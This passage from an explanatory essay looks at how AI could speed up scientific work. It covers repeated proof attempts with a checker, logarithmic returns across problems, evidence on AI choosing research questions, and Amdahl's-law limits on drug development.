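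Diminishing returns mean something different for proofs than for temperature forecasts, because a forecast can become slightly more accurate while a proof is either correct or not. Suppose an AI system makes independent attempts at a problem, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Its chance of solving the problem is about 10 percent with 1,000 attempts, 63 percent with 10,000, and almost 100 percent with 100,000. A problem can therefore seem out of reach until one or two more tenfold increases in computing power make a solution nearly certain.

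Across many problems, returns could still be logarithmic. If as many problems required 1,000 to 10,000 attempts as required 10,000 to 100,000, each tenfold increase in attempts would solve about the same number of new problems. But some problems might be far more important than others, so solving the same number each time need not produce the same amount of scientific progress.

A proof checker also removes the difficulty of choosing among candidates, which limited the benefit of running AlphaFold many times. Every additional attempt at a proof can help, because the checker can identify a correct one. Most sciences have no such checker, so researchers must test a proposed drug or a new climate theory through experiments or observations, however many alternatives an AI system considers.

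Evidence on choosing questions is thinner, and most of it comes from AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison in which its model made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. It also cites a study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and another that found weaknesses in judgment and execution. None of these comparisons measured whether AI chose questions that turned out to matter years later.

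The prediction cases are therefore most useful for forecasting research that resembles them, such as simulating a material or screening possible drugs. They are of little use for forecasting how quickly AI could prove theorems, where thinking and checking take up nearly all the time, so Amdahl's law allows a very large speed-up. In a ten-year drug project that includes six years of experiments and trials, the same improvement in AI could save at most four years unless those stages also became faster.
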